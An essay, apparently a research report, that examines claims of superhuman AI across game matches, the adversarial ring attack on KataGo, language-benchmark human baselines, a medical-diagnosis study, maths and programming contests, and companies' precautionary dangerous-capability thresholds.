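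Before the trial, the AI researcher Alex Irpan (2019) expected somebody to find a simple strategy that the system would struggle with. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told GamesBeat afterwards that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-programmed bots. Both were partly right. One team had a method that worked repeatedly, but thousands of others did not manage to copy it in the time available.

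### Which advantages are unfair

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) collected the main complaints about these matches. One came from a *Motherboard* article that called OpenAI Five's advantages "basically cheating" and noted that tournaments had disqualified people for using programmable mice. The paper also cited an argument in defence of AlphaStar's unit control, that researchers who want to solve real problems should be pleased when a system makes full use of its strengths. It concluded that no comparison between a person and an AI can be completely fair.

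They were asking whether a game can show that an AI has human-level intelligence, and their conclusion is reasonable for that question. Comparing performance at a stated task is easier. One useful test is whether the machine would keep its advantage in an ordinary tournament, with the same screen and controls as everyone else.

A version of AlphaStar held to the physical limits of human hands would still think fast and could still play for hours without getting tired or nervous. These advantages are part of being a machine, and a system that wins because of them is better at the game. A reader commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argued that people can already click fast enough to make many of AlphaStar's moves, but can't work out what to do in time. If so, the limited version would keep much of its advantage in battle.

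AlphaStar's advantage from seeing the whole map came from the way DeepMind connected it to the game, and would disappear if its human opponents had the same view. Sending commands without a mouse is a similar advantage. The 17-hero limit is a more serious problem for a claim that OpenAI Five was superhuman at Dota 2, because the program could not play most of the heroes and so could not have entered an ordinary tournament.

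The answer also depends on what people want to learn from the match. Korzekwa was mainly interested in whether AI could make better decisions than people, so he wanted matches in which speed was not a large advantage. Someone who only wants to know whether a machine can win at StarCraft has less reason to slow it down.

### Go: a clear lead and a hidden weakness

These complaints don't apply to Go, where players take turns and both see the whole board. The evidence that programs overtook people at Go is also much stronger. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. That October a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten him. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) reasoned that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version should win more than half. She therefore dated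 superhuman Go to 2017.

Later results supported this. Wang and colleagues note that another program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, which a player of equal strength to them would do about once in a million attempts. KataGo then beat ELF OpenGo.

Grace's argument assumes that if one player beats a second, and the second beats a third, the first will usually beat the third. The ring attack on KataGo showed that this assumption can fail badly, since the attacking program beat KataGo but lost to amateurs. In the games it lost to the attacker, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captured its ring of stones.

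Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attack carried over poorly to two programs it had never trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

People adapted the trick more successfully. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would almost certainly let a professional beat anyone.

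### Attempts to fix KataGo

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it started winning again. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested a later version of this defence and two others. The table gives the win rate of an attacker trained against each defence.

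| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The last defence tested whether the weakness came from the design of KataGo's network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board and so might have trouble recognising a large ring. The researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly, and it had the same weakness. They now suspect self-play, because a program that practises only against itself may rarely meet the positions that would expose its mistakes.

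They also found an attack that did not use a ring. It tricked a December 2023 version of KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it worked less well when KataGo searched further.

The defences did make some attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a freshly trained attacker won 81% of games when the defended program examined 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Blocking a known attack took much less computation than finding a new one, so the researchers thought that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. As of those 2024 tests, no defence had stopped newly trained attackers.

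### What retirement prevents

KataGo became public in 2019. Many enthusiasts and professionals used it for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one exploited the ring weakness in that time. Wang and colleagues found it by training a program against KataGo, which was possible because the system was still available.

OpenAI announced OpenAI Five's retirement from competition two days after it beat OG, much as IBM had retired Deep Blue after its win over Kasparov. A public trial followed and lasted just over three days. One team won ten games in a row, but the trial ended before other teams could learn whether they could do the same or OpenAI could show that it could fix the problem. Berner and colleagues later trained a new version that won over 98% of games against the one that had beaten OG, but as the Go attacks show, beating another program doesn't guarantee that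 a system can withstand a strategy designed to exploit it.

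## Language tests and medical diagnosis: how the human score was set

Language models and medical AI systems rarely face an opponent. Researchers test them mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. For comparison, they ask a group of people to answer some of the questions and use the group's score as the human baseline. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that the field's usual convention is to treat a problem as solved once a system working alone beats that baseline.

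A human baseline can be low because the people tested were poorly paid, hurried, or unable to look anything up. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such conditions matter on questions about images. In their main study, 100 people answered two-choice questions from ten benchmarks. They got 67% right when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds, and 81% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the lower score and only six beat the higher one.

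An 80-millisecond glimpse is an extreme condition, but readers usually can't tell what conditions a benchmark used. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced image benchmarks. Fifty-two gave no human score, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit. Human scores can also look too high. On V*, which asks about small details in large images, the published human score is 99%, but participants in Kang and colleagues' study scored 61% at best, possibly because the details were too small to see on a fixed-size screen.

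### SuperGLUE, 2019 to 2021

SuperGLUE is a set of eight tests of English-language understanding, released by researchers from several universities and companies. *SuperGLUE* (2019), the paper that introduced it, put the human score at 89.8 and the best model's at 71.5, and predicted that the gap would be challenging to close. About 20 months later, in January 2021, Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance with a score of 89.9, and that a combination of several DeBERTa models had reached 90.3. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* reported that a Google system had also passed the human score.

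Microsoft qualified the headline in the body of its announcement, writing that DeBERTa was "by no means" at human level in understanding language. Its reason was that people can combine what they have learned from different tasks to solve a new one with little or no demonstration.

The lead was also too small to be strong evidence that the models did better than people. People answered only a sample of the questions on several of the tests, while the models answered all of them. By a rough calculation, this sampling alone gives the human average a standard error of about half a point. The single model led by 0.1 points, about a fifth of the standard error, and the combined model led by 0.5 points, about one standard error.

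*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* traced the sources of the human scores. For four of the eight tests, the SuperGLUE team hired crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk at $23.75 an hour. The workers practised on 30 examples per test, and the team kept those who did at least as well as the median worker. The other four scores came from earlier papers, each with its own method. The table compares the methods.

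| Test | Task | Share of the test people answered | How their answers became a score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 3% | Majority vote of five | 89.0 |
| RTE | Whether one statement follows from another | 17% | Majority vote of five | 93.6 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 21% | Average of individual scores | 80.0 |
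| MultiRC | Questions with several correct answers | 100% | Majority vote of four | 81.8 |

The WiC baseline is roughly one person's score, while the RTE baseline is the score of a small group's majority vote, so the two numbers measure different things. A majority vote is usually more accurate than the individual voters. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. A vote on WiC would have helped less than this, because people often get the same questions wrong.

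Voting and the selection of better workers raised the human score. Low pay may have reduced it on ReCoRD, a reading test for which 2,257 crowdworkers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, but nobody repeated the test at higher pay to find out. None of the methods involved finding the best people at the task, so even a clear win over this baseline would have shown only that a model was better than a group of crowdworkers.

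### Errors in the answer key

A model can also outscore people by agreeing with mistakes in the answer key. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", but the key gives "yes" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. A MultiRC question has both "Mass of the object" and "The object's mass" as possible answers, and the key marks the first true and the second false, so a person who answers consistently has to get one of them wrong.

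MultiRC lowered the average human score on SuperGLUE from 93.1 across the other seven tests to 89.8 overall. On MultiRC, people scored 81.8 when each answer counted separately, but they picked the complete set of correct answers for only 51.9% of the questions, and SuperGLUE averages these two figures. We can't tell how much of the shortfall came from a faulty answer key and how much from human carelessness, but a model trained on similar examples could learn patterns in the key that a person with little or no practice could not.

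GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, provides better evidence of this. Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman looked separately at the questions on which five people all gave the same answer. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* reports that this shifted the comparison in people's favour by more than three points on average. Some of that shift is automatic, because people tend to be right when they agree. But on some tests the models did worse on these clear questions than on the full set. Clear questions should have been easier for the models too, unless they had been relying on quirks in the data.

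Hiring better-qualified people would not necessarily have helped. At a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022, 25 participants answered six WiC questions, and most of them disagreed with the answer key on three. One question compared "Fall asleep" with "She fell to pieces after she lost her work". In the key, these are the same sense of "fall", but 17 of the 24 people who answered disagreed. Six questions, possibly chosen because they were debatable, can't give an error rate for the whole test, but they do show that people who know more about language can agree with the key less.

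The problem is worse on questions of social judgement. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, ethics and other people's beliefs. On average, the participants' answers matched the answer key 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they matched it 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The participants moved sliders instead of choosing an option, which may account for some of the disagreement. Even so, a model that matched this key 90% of the time would look superhuman without being a better judge of what is supportive.

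### Microsoft's diagnosis study, 2025

In 2025, Microsoft published *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, in which Nori, Daswani and colleagues reported that an AI system correctly diagnosed 85.5% of difficult medical cases, while physicians correctly diagnosed 19.9%. They called this "superhuman performance".

The researchers took 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between 2017 and 2025. A physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only the findings requested. If the original case doesn't include a test, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, so that a missing result doesn't give away that the physician or AI system is on the wrong track. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1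 to 5, and 4 or above counts as correct.

These automated parts proved fairly reliable. Physicians reviewed 508 Gatekeeper responses, flagged eight as potential problems and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. When human graders disagreed with the automated one, it had usually been too strict.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one tracks the cost, and one checks for errors. The highest score came from running several panels and combining their conclusions. OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without the panel format, so the format was not the main reason for the lead.

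The human baseline came from 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They completed an average of 36 cases each, taking about 12 minutes per case. The best of them got 41% right. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to finish as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry.

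The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the headline AI score covers all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on the newest cases, so this mismatch does not explain their lead over the physicians. Most of those cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. The top version spent $7,184 per case in simulated costs, against the physicians' $2,963, but a version that spent $2,396 still scored 79.9%, so the AI's lead did not depend on ordering more tests.

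The choice of people matters more. Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), called the physicians "experts". They were experienced, but the journal's cases are among the hardest in medicine and often need several specialists. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a family doctor would normally refer many of these patients.

### The ban on search, books and colleagues

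Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information. The published cases are online, so a search could have found the answer. Some search engines also display AI-written summaries, and the researchers wanted to measure what the physicians could do themselves. King and Nori add that the physicians had no colleagues or textbooks to consult, and defend this as "a fair comparison to raw human performance".

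The risk that doctors would find the answer is a good reason to ban open web searches. It does not explain why they could not use textbooks printed before the case was published, or consult colleagues who had not read it. The researchers could also have looked for unpublished cases.

The argument about raw performance is harder to dismiss. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and machines the same tools, and the standard instructions for the AI models also allowed only questions, tests and a diagnosis. But language models are trained on a huge amount of medical text, whereas physicians learn to look up what they don't remember. Giving both the same tools therefore shows what each has stored, but not whether the AI is better than a physician in normal practice.

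*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objects both to these restrictions and to the sample of 21 physicians. The small sample matters less than the restrictions. If the physicians' individual scores had a standard deviation of about 10 points, their average would have a standard error of about 2 points, far smaller than the 65-point gap. Testing two hundred more generalists under the same rules would make the average more precise, but it would not show how physicians score without the restrictions.

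Other medical studies have imposed similar bans. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), nine clinicians diagnosed rare diseases without references or tools. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) had physicians first give a diagnosis from their own knowledge, then reconsider the same cases with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. This design is more informative because the internet-only group, which the Microsoft study lacked, shows how much ordinary searching adds. The trial's main outcome was the physicians' accuracy, so it mainly tests whether AI helps physicians rather than whether it outperforms them.

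The gap can also be smaller with different cases. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a system called Doctorina correctly diagnosed about 82% of 150 primary-care cases. Physicians got 64% of the simplest cases right and 37% of the most complex. Doctorina led by about 20 points on the simplest cases and 43 on the most complex, but the study had too few complex cases to establish that the lead grows with difficulty. The systems and scoring also differed from Microsoft's, which could also explain the smaller gap.

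A comparison with specialists can lead to a more modest claim. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tested an AI system against residents, junior physicians and senior physicians on 82 hormone-related cases and called the system "expert-competitive".

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) used the *New England Journal* series differently, to set a higher bar. In these case conferences, expert physicians explain their reasoning to their peers. A system called CaBot wrote its own versions, and physicians who were not told whether a person or CaBot had written a text misidentified the source in 46 of 62 trials. They also rated CaBot's versions favourably. This is evidence that AI can match well-prepared experts in explaining a case, though a convincing explanation can still reach the wrong diagnosis.

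### Reviews of human baselines

The faults in these two cases are common. In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines using a checklist for how researchers design, carry out and report them. Romero and colleagues, including Wei, summarise the main faults, all of which SuperGLUE had: small or convenience samples, different sets of questions for people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty.

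Many benchmarks have no human baseline. In the data behind *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, 146 papers gave one and 305 did not. Other benchmarks take theirs from published studies. *CogArena* (2026), a set of behavioural experiments for AI, did this for most of its human scores instead of testing people on its own versions of the tasks. It warns that its version of one memory test is probably easier than the original, so people taking it would likely score higher than the published figure.

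Even human baselines collected in the same year can follow opposite rules about tools. *AwarenessBench* (2026) let people use calculators and dictionaries but banned search engines and chatbots. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) let its 424 participants use the internet and AI tools, as long as they did not rely only on AI. A reader who sees only "human baseline" in a results table could easily confuse the two.

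Reporting standards are meant to prevent this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for companies' chemical and biological safety tests, asks for the number of people tested, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the resources they had, and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* also asks researchers to publish each person's answers. This would be especially useful for judging superhuman claims, because others could then work out the best person's score, which they can't do from an average.

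Researchers can also underestimate AI. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of academic papers that tested language models and found that the median paper used a model well behind the best one available at the time. But about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A forecaster who relied on such papers could date a milestone too late, just as one who relied on a weak human baseline could date it too early.

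### Scales for the whole population

Two proposals from 2026 would compare AI with a much broader population, so that researchers could not choose a convenient group. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving the same tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each of ten abilities, such as memory and reasoning.

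Comparing a system with adults in general works well for general abilities but poorly for specialised ones. Well under 1% of adults are physicians, so a system could outperform 99% of adults at diagnosis and still be worse than an average doctor. Burnell and colleagues don't propose their sample as a test of professional skill, and they caution that even a 99th-percentile result would need further scrutiny.

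Romero and colleagues go further and try to estimate how the whole world would do. They give each question a difficulty level,

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, one person in ten can answer a level-1 question and one in a hundred can answer a level-2 question. Equal steps therefore mean equal changes in rarity, whatever the subject.

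Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world, so the researchers start from people who took existing school and reasoning tests. They give a language model each question, the group's success rate and a description of the group. The model estimates the worldwide success rate, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and health. To check the method, the researchers used it to predict a full group's results from those of a subgroup. The best versions made only small errors, but this check does not cover the largest step, which is extrapolating from people who took these tests to everyone else.

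The scale also provides little information about the very best people. Its top level is 5 and above. With a base of 10, one person in 100,000 could answer a level-5 question, or about 80,000 people worldwide. The actual base varies between abilities, but a model that solves such questions could far outperform the average person and still have thousands of human equals.

### When the machine is far ahead

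A poor human baseline matters less as AI's lead over it grows. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems have often gone from well below expert level to matching or exceeding it within one or two years. When researchers introduced GPQA, a graduate-level science test, in late 2023, experts scored 65%, or 74% after excluding mistakes they recognised themselves. The best model scored 39%. Models then gained about 49 points in a year, so the choice of expert score changes the date they reached expert level by only two or three months.

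The size of the gap also supports Microsoft's claim. To close it, ordinary tools would have to raise generalists' scores from 20% to more than 80%. Even GPT-4o, a weaker model without the doctor panel, scored 49.3%, above the best physician. AI was very probably better than a lone generalist at these cases, and probably would have been even if the generalist had a few textbooks.

But a large lead over generalists does not show how the AI would do against specialists or a hospital team. Margondai and colleagues discount the result for this reason, and also because the cases were unusually hard, outside help was banned and Microsoft had a role in testing its own system. The benchmark also can't show that AI is better than the physicians who diagnosed the published cases, because their final diagnoses are the answer key and would score 100% by definition. Nori and colleagues ask, but don't answer,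 whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with whole teams.

A change in conditions can reverse even a very large lead. Margondai and colleagues cite results from RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, that Stanford's AI Index published in 2025. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so the 32-hour result may be different now. But someone who saw only the two-hour result could have thought the lead was too large for the time limit to matter.

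In 2023, two years after DeBERTa's announcement, the top five systems on SuperGLUE were still below the human score on three of its eight tests. On two of those three, the human score was 100, so a model could at best tie.

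## Mathematics and programming contests, 2025 to 2026: perfect scores on tests with a ceiling

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had scored 100% at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* noted that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. The two systems had therefore tied with the best human contestants, and they couldn't have beaten them because the test has a ceiling of 42 points.

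Ten months earlier, an OpenAI system had beaten the best human team at a programming contest by one problem out of 12. Neither result is strong evidence that AI was better than the best people. AI has since proved major open results in mathematics, which is much better evidence.

### Six problems, six ties

The IMO has six problems, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Contestants write full proofs, each worth up to seven points. According to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*, three of the students with 42 points were on the Chinese team.

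Huawei's system tied with each of the seven students with perfect scores on all six problems, much as Chinook and Tinsley drew six games in Boston. It would have the same score whether it could solve far harder problems or had been lucky to solve these.

Luck matters because there are only six problems. Suppose a contestant has the same chance, p, of fully solving each one. The chance of a perfect score is then p⁶, which is 94% if p is 0.99 and 53% if p is 0.9. The stronger contestant is only about 1.8 times as likely to get a perfect score. A contestant with a 61% chance on each problem would get one about one time in 20. These figures are rough because real IMO problems vary a lot in difficulty.

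At the 2026 IMO, two hard problems, 3 and 6, accounted for most of the gap between a gold medal and a perfect score. NVIDIA also entered a system, which scored 30, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the system got full marks on the other four problems and one point each on 3 and 6. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists almost the same marks for Kevin Wai, a gold medallist who scored zero on problem 3.

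The 2025 IMO problems were similarly uneven in difficulty. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 by solving five problems and missing the sixth. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* pointed out that the five were easy to medium and the sixth was "brutal". The score therefore put AI's ability somewhere between those levels, whereas a perfect score would have set no upper limit.

Each problem also has a maximum score of seven points. Problem 3 in 2026 was a game in which two players cut up and share out pieces of wood. People usually turned it into a question about connected networks, but Xiaohongshu's system found a more concise proof by induction, according to a Chinese olympiad medallist cited in 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026). A student with a longer but complete proof would get the same score.

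The ceiling also hides differences between AI systems. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on the 2026 problems, each in its own company's coding agent and in a new agent, AutoFyn. AutoFyn raised GLM 5.2's average score from 20.7 to 32. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both agents, so the test could not show whether AutoFyn helped it. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), another agent system solved all six problems with either of two models, and also got full marks on that year's physics and informatics olympiads. On Lean-Eval, a test with much more room for improvement, the same system raised GPT-5.6's score from 112 to 251 out of 304.

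Even a harder IMO would not have shown whether an AI system was better than the best humans, because contestants must be under 20. A system that finished clearly ahead of all 666 contestants would have been better than the best students, but not necessarily better than professional mathematicians given the same problems.

### Who graded the work

The table shows how the main entries compare. The programming contests are discussed below.

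| Contest and developer | Result | Official entry | Grader | Time and attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025, Google DeepMind | 35/42 | Yes | IMO coordinators | Students' time limit |
| IMO 2025, OpenAI | 35/42 | No | Former IMO medallists | Students' time limit |
| IMO 2026, Huawei | 42/42 | Yes | IMO graders | Deadline after the students' exam |
| IMO 2026, Xiaohongshu | 42/42 | Yes | IMO graders | Same deadline, with many drafts |
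| IMO 2026, NVIDIA | 30/42 | Yes | IMO graders | Many drafts |
| ICPC 2025, OpenAI | 12/12 | Yes, in an AI track | The contest's judging system | 5 hours, up to nine submissions on a problem |
| AtCoder 2025, OpenAI | Second place | Yes, as an exhibition | Automatic scoring | 10 hours, repeated submissions |

In 2026 the companies received each day's problems after the students had finished and had to submit their proofs by a deadline. 网易's *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026) reports that graders from different countries marked Xiaohongshu's proofs by the usual standards. 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming Huawei's 42 points. The problems were new, so the systems could not have memorised the answers.

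The conditions still favoured the machines. Students work alone with pen and paper, while Xiaohongshu's system could run Python code. It wrote several candidate proofs, looked for gaps, repaired them and repeated the process. 机器之心 describes this method in detail but gives no figures for the number of drafts or the computing power. Xiaohongshu told reporters that nobody intervened while the system worked.

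*华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) reports that Huawei's system could use outside tools for algebra and for drawing geometric figures, and that Huawei had optimised it for contests and it was not a general-purpose model. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (Van Weelie, 2026) reports that Xiaohongshu's perfect score belongs to a branch of its model inside specially built software, and that the version the company released in August is different. A system built for one contest can still be superhuman at that contest, as a chess computer can be at chess, but its score is not evidence about a different version that the public can download.

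Outside the official process, Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four more AI systems and reported that all four scored 42. Das concluded that AI had "officially moved well past IMO math". Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which made one of the four. Das may be right, but the scores aren't enough to establish it, because a system that had only just reached the level of the best students could also have scored 42.

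NVIDIA's researchers used AI models to grade their entry's proofs during the contest, which allows a useful check on unofficial grading. The models' total was about 32, two points above the official score. The error was small, but it all came from problems 3 and 6, which decide whether a paper is perfect. The models gave those proofs more credit than the official graders, who awarded one point each.

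Official grading was in dispute the year before. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI chatbots claim gold at International Math Olympiad* cites a report that OpenAI had not entered the 2025 contest. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs instead. Google DeepMind had been invited, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described its result as "officially graded and certified" in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced.

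sragavan99 (2025), a grader at that contest, wrote in *IMO 2025* that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best", because asking a few graders to check some proofs is different from going through the full process. Google DeepMind's score of 35 points is still fairly secure, because Dolinar had publicly confirmed it. The grader also asked for someone outside the AI companies to set and publish the test conditions. That request is harder to dismiss, because without those conditions we can't tell how much of a system's score came from extra computing power or repeated attempts.

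### A lead of one problem

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the top programming contest for university teams. Each team of three shares one computer and has five hours to write programs that solve a set of problems. A judging system runs each program on hidden test data and accepts or rejects it.

At the world finals in Baku in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). OpenAI competed in an official AI track with the same problems and time limit as the human teams. It used GPT-5 and an experimental model, which chose the programs to submit. The system solved 11 problems on the first submission and the last on the ninth. Human teams may also resubmit, and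 a rejected attempt adds a 20-minute penalty in the tie-break but doesn't reduce their number of solved problems. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it used.

Both sides solved 11 of the problems, so the lead depends on the remaining one, as Chinook's 1995 win over Lafferty depended on a single decisive game.

The ICPC result is somewhat stronger than that comparison suggests, because none of the 139 human teams solved the problem that St Petersburg missed. Google DeepMind's system did solve it, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was just lucky. But Google's system solved only ten problems, so it must have missed two that St Petersburg solved.

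The students might also have done better with a computer each. Contest rules make each team share one, while OpenAI's models didn't have to take turns typing. OpenAI's system was clearly among the best performers in Baku. But because it had a perfect score and led by only one problem, the contest could not show how far ahead it was, or whether it would have won again with 12 different problems.

### A contest without a ceiling

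Some programming contests don't have a maximum score. In July 2025 the Japanese company AtCoder held the heuristic division of its World Tour Finals in Tokyo, where contestants had ten hours to work on one optimisation problem, guiding robots across a grid in as few steps as possible. Nobody can compute the perfect answer to such a problem in the time available, so a better solution is nearly always possible.

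Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had worked on OpenAI Five, won with a score about 9.5% higher than OpenAI's second-place entry. Ars Technica's *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* (2025) reported that all contestants used the same hardware, supplied by AtCoder, and could resubmit after a five-minute wait. OpenAI sponsored the event, as IBM had sponsored the match in which its computer beat Kasparov.

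A score without a ceiling can show which of two contestants did better even when both did extremely well. But this was one problem on one day, so Dębiak's win does not establish that he was better on average. OpenAI's system also finished ahead of every other human finalist. Then, that December, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI finished first among about 800 participants in one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests. That was also a single contest, so it doesn't establish when AI became better than the best people at these problems.

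### Proofs that need no opponent

AI has since solved open problems, which no contest could set because nobody knew the answers. In July 2026, in the same week as the IMO results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture dates from 1939, and NetEase names Yitang Zhang among the leading mathematicians who had struggled with it.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which are sets of formulas that turn n numbers into n other numbers using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Such a map, F, has a Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from its derivatives that measures how F stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if

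det(J_F) = c, where c is a constant other than zero,

then another polynomial map can always undo F and recover the original numbers.

Finding a counterexample took 87 years, but a computer can check one in two steps using exact arithmetic. It differentiates the formulas to confirm that the determinant is a nonzero constant, then confirms that two different sets of numbers produce the same output. If they do, no map can undo F, because there is no way to tell which input the output came from.

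Most of the difficulties with contest scores don't arise here. The result doesn't depend on who graded it, whether the AI company was an official entrant, or how many attempts and how much computing power it used. It doesn't need a human opponent on the day either, since any mathematician could have tried to settle the conjecture since 1939. They would have had much more favourable conditions than in an exam hall, with no time limit and any books, colleagues or computers they wanted.

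Open problems also have no ceiling, because mathematicians can always turn to a harder one. The IMO has a maximum score, so it could not show whether AI was better than the best students. Mathematicians working with AI found the counterexample, which generations of mathematicians had not managed to do without it.

Even so, one solved problem doesn't measure average ability. Some open problems have lasted because few people worked on them, though this hardly applies to the Jacobian conjecture, which was famous. Selective reporting is still a concern, because researchers can give a model hundreds of open problems and publish only the successes. To estimate how often AI succeeds where experts fail, they would have to choose the problems in advance and report every attempt. Because Fable 5 did not work alone, the counterexample is also better evidence about people and AI working together than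 about the model by itself.

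## Biology and cyber thresholds, 2025 to 2026: treated as reached because they could not be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not determined that the model needed them. OpenAI made similar decisions for biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and for cyberattacks in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. In each case the company tested its model against a dangerous-capability threshold, could not rule out that the model had reached it, and so treated the threshold as reached.

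A precautionary classification of this kind shows which safeguards a company has switched on, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model can do. Yet the press, and on one occasion OpenAI's chief executive, described it as a finding about the model's abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI did announce such a finding, for its Astra model, this time with direct evidence.

### How a company tests for a threshold

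Because a company can't let novices try to make a biological weapon with its model's help, it uses proxies to estimate how much the model would help them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes the main kinds. The model answers written questions about laboratory work, and the company compares its score with that of experts. The model also attempts longer, multi-step computer tasks. In an uplift trial, some people do a task with the model's help and others do it without. In red-teaming, biosecurity specialists question the model at length to see how much dangerous help it gives.

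Testers try not to underestimate the model. Anthropic tested versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and its decision-makers saw every score that any version achieved during training. One team wrote up the results and a second team criticised them. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the company's safety policy then made the decision.

That last step is a judgement because many of the tests are better at showing that a model lacks a skill than that it has one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an invented example, a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, since the test is much easier than the real work, but a higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has it. As models improve, they pass more of these easy tests. A company can therefore lose the ability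 to rule out a threshold long before it can show that a model has reached it.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

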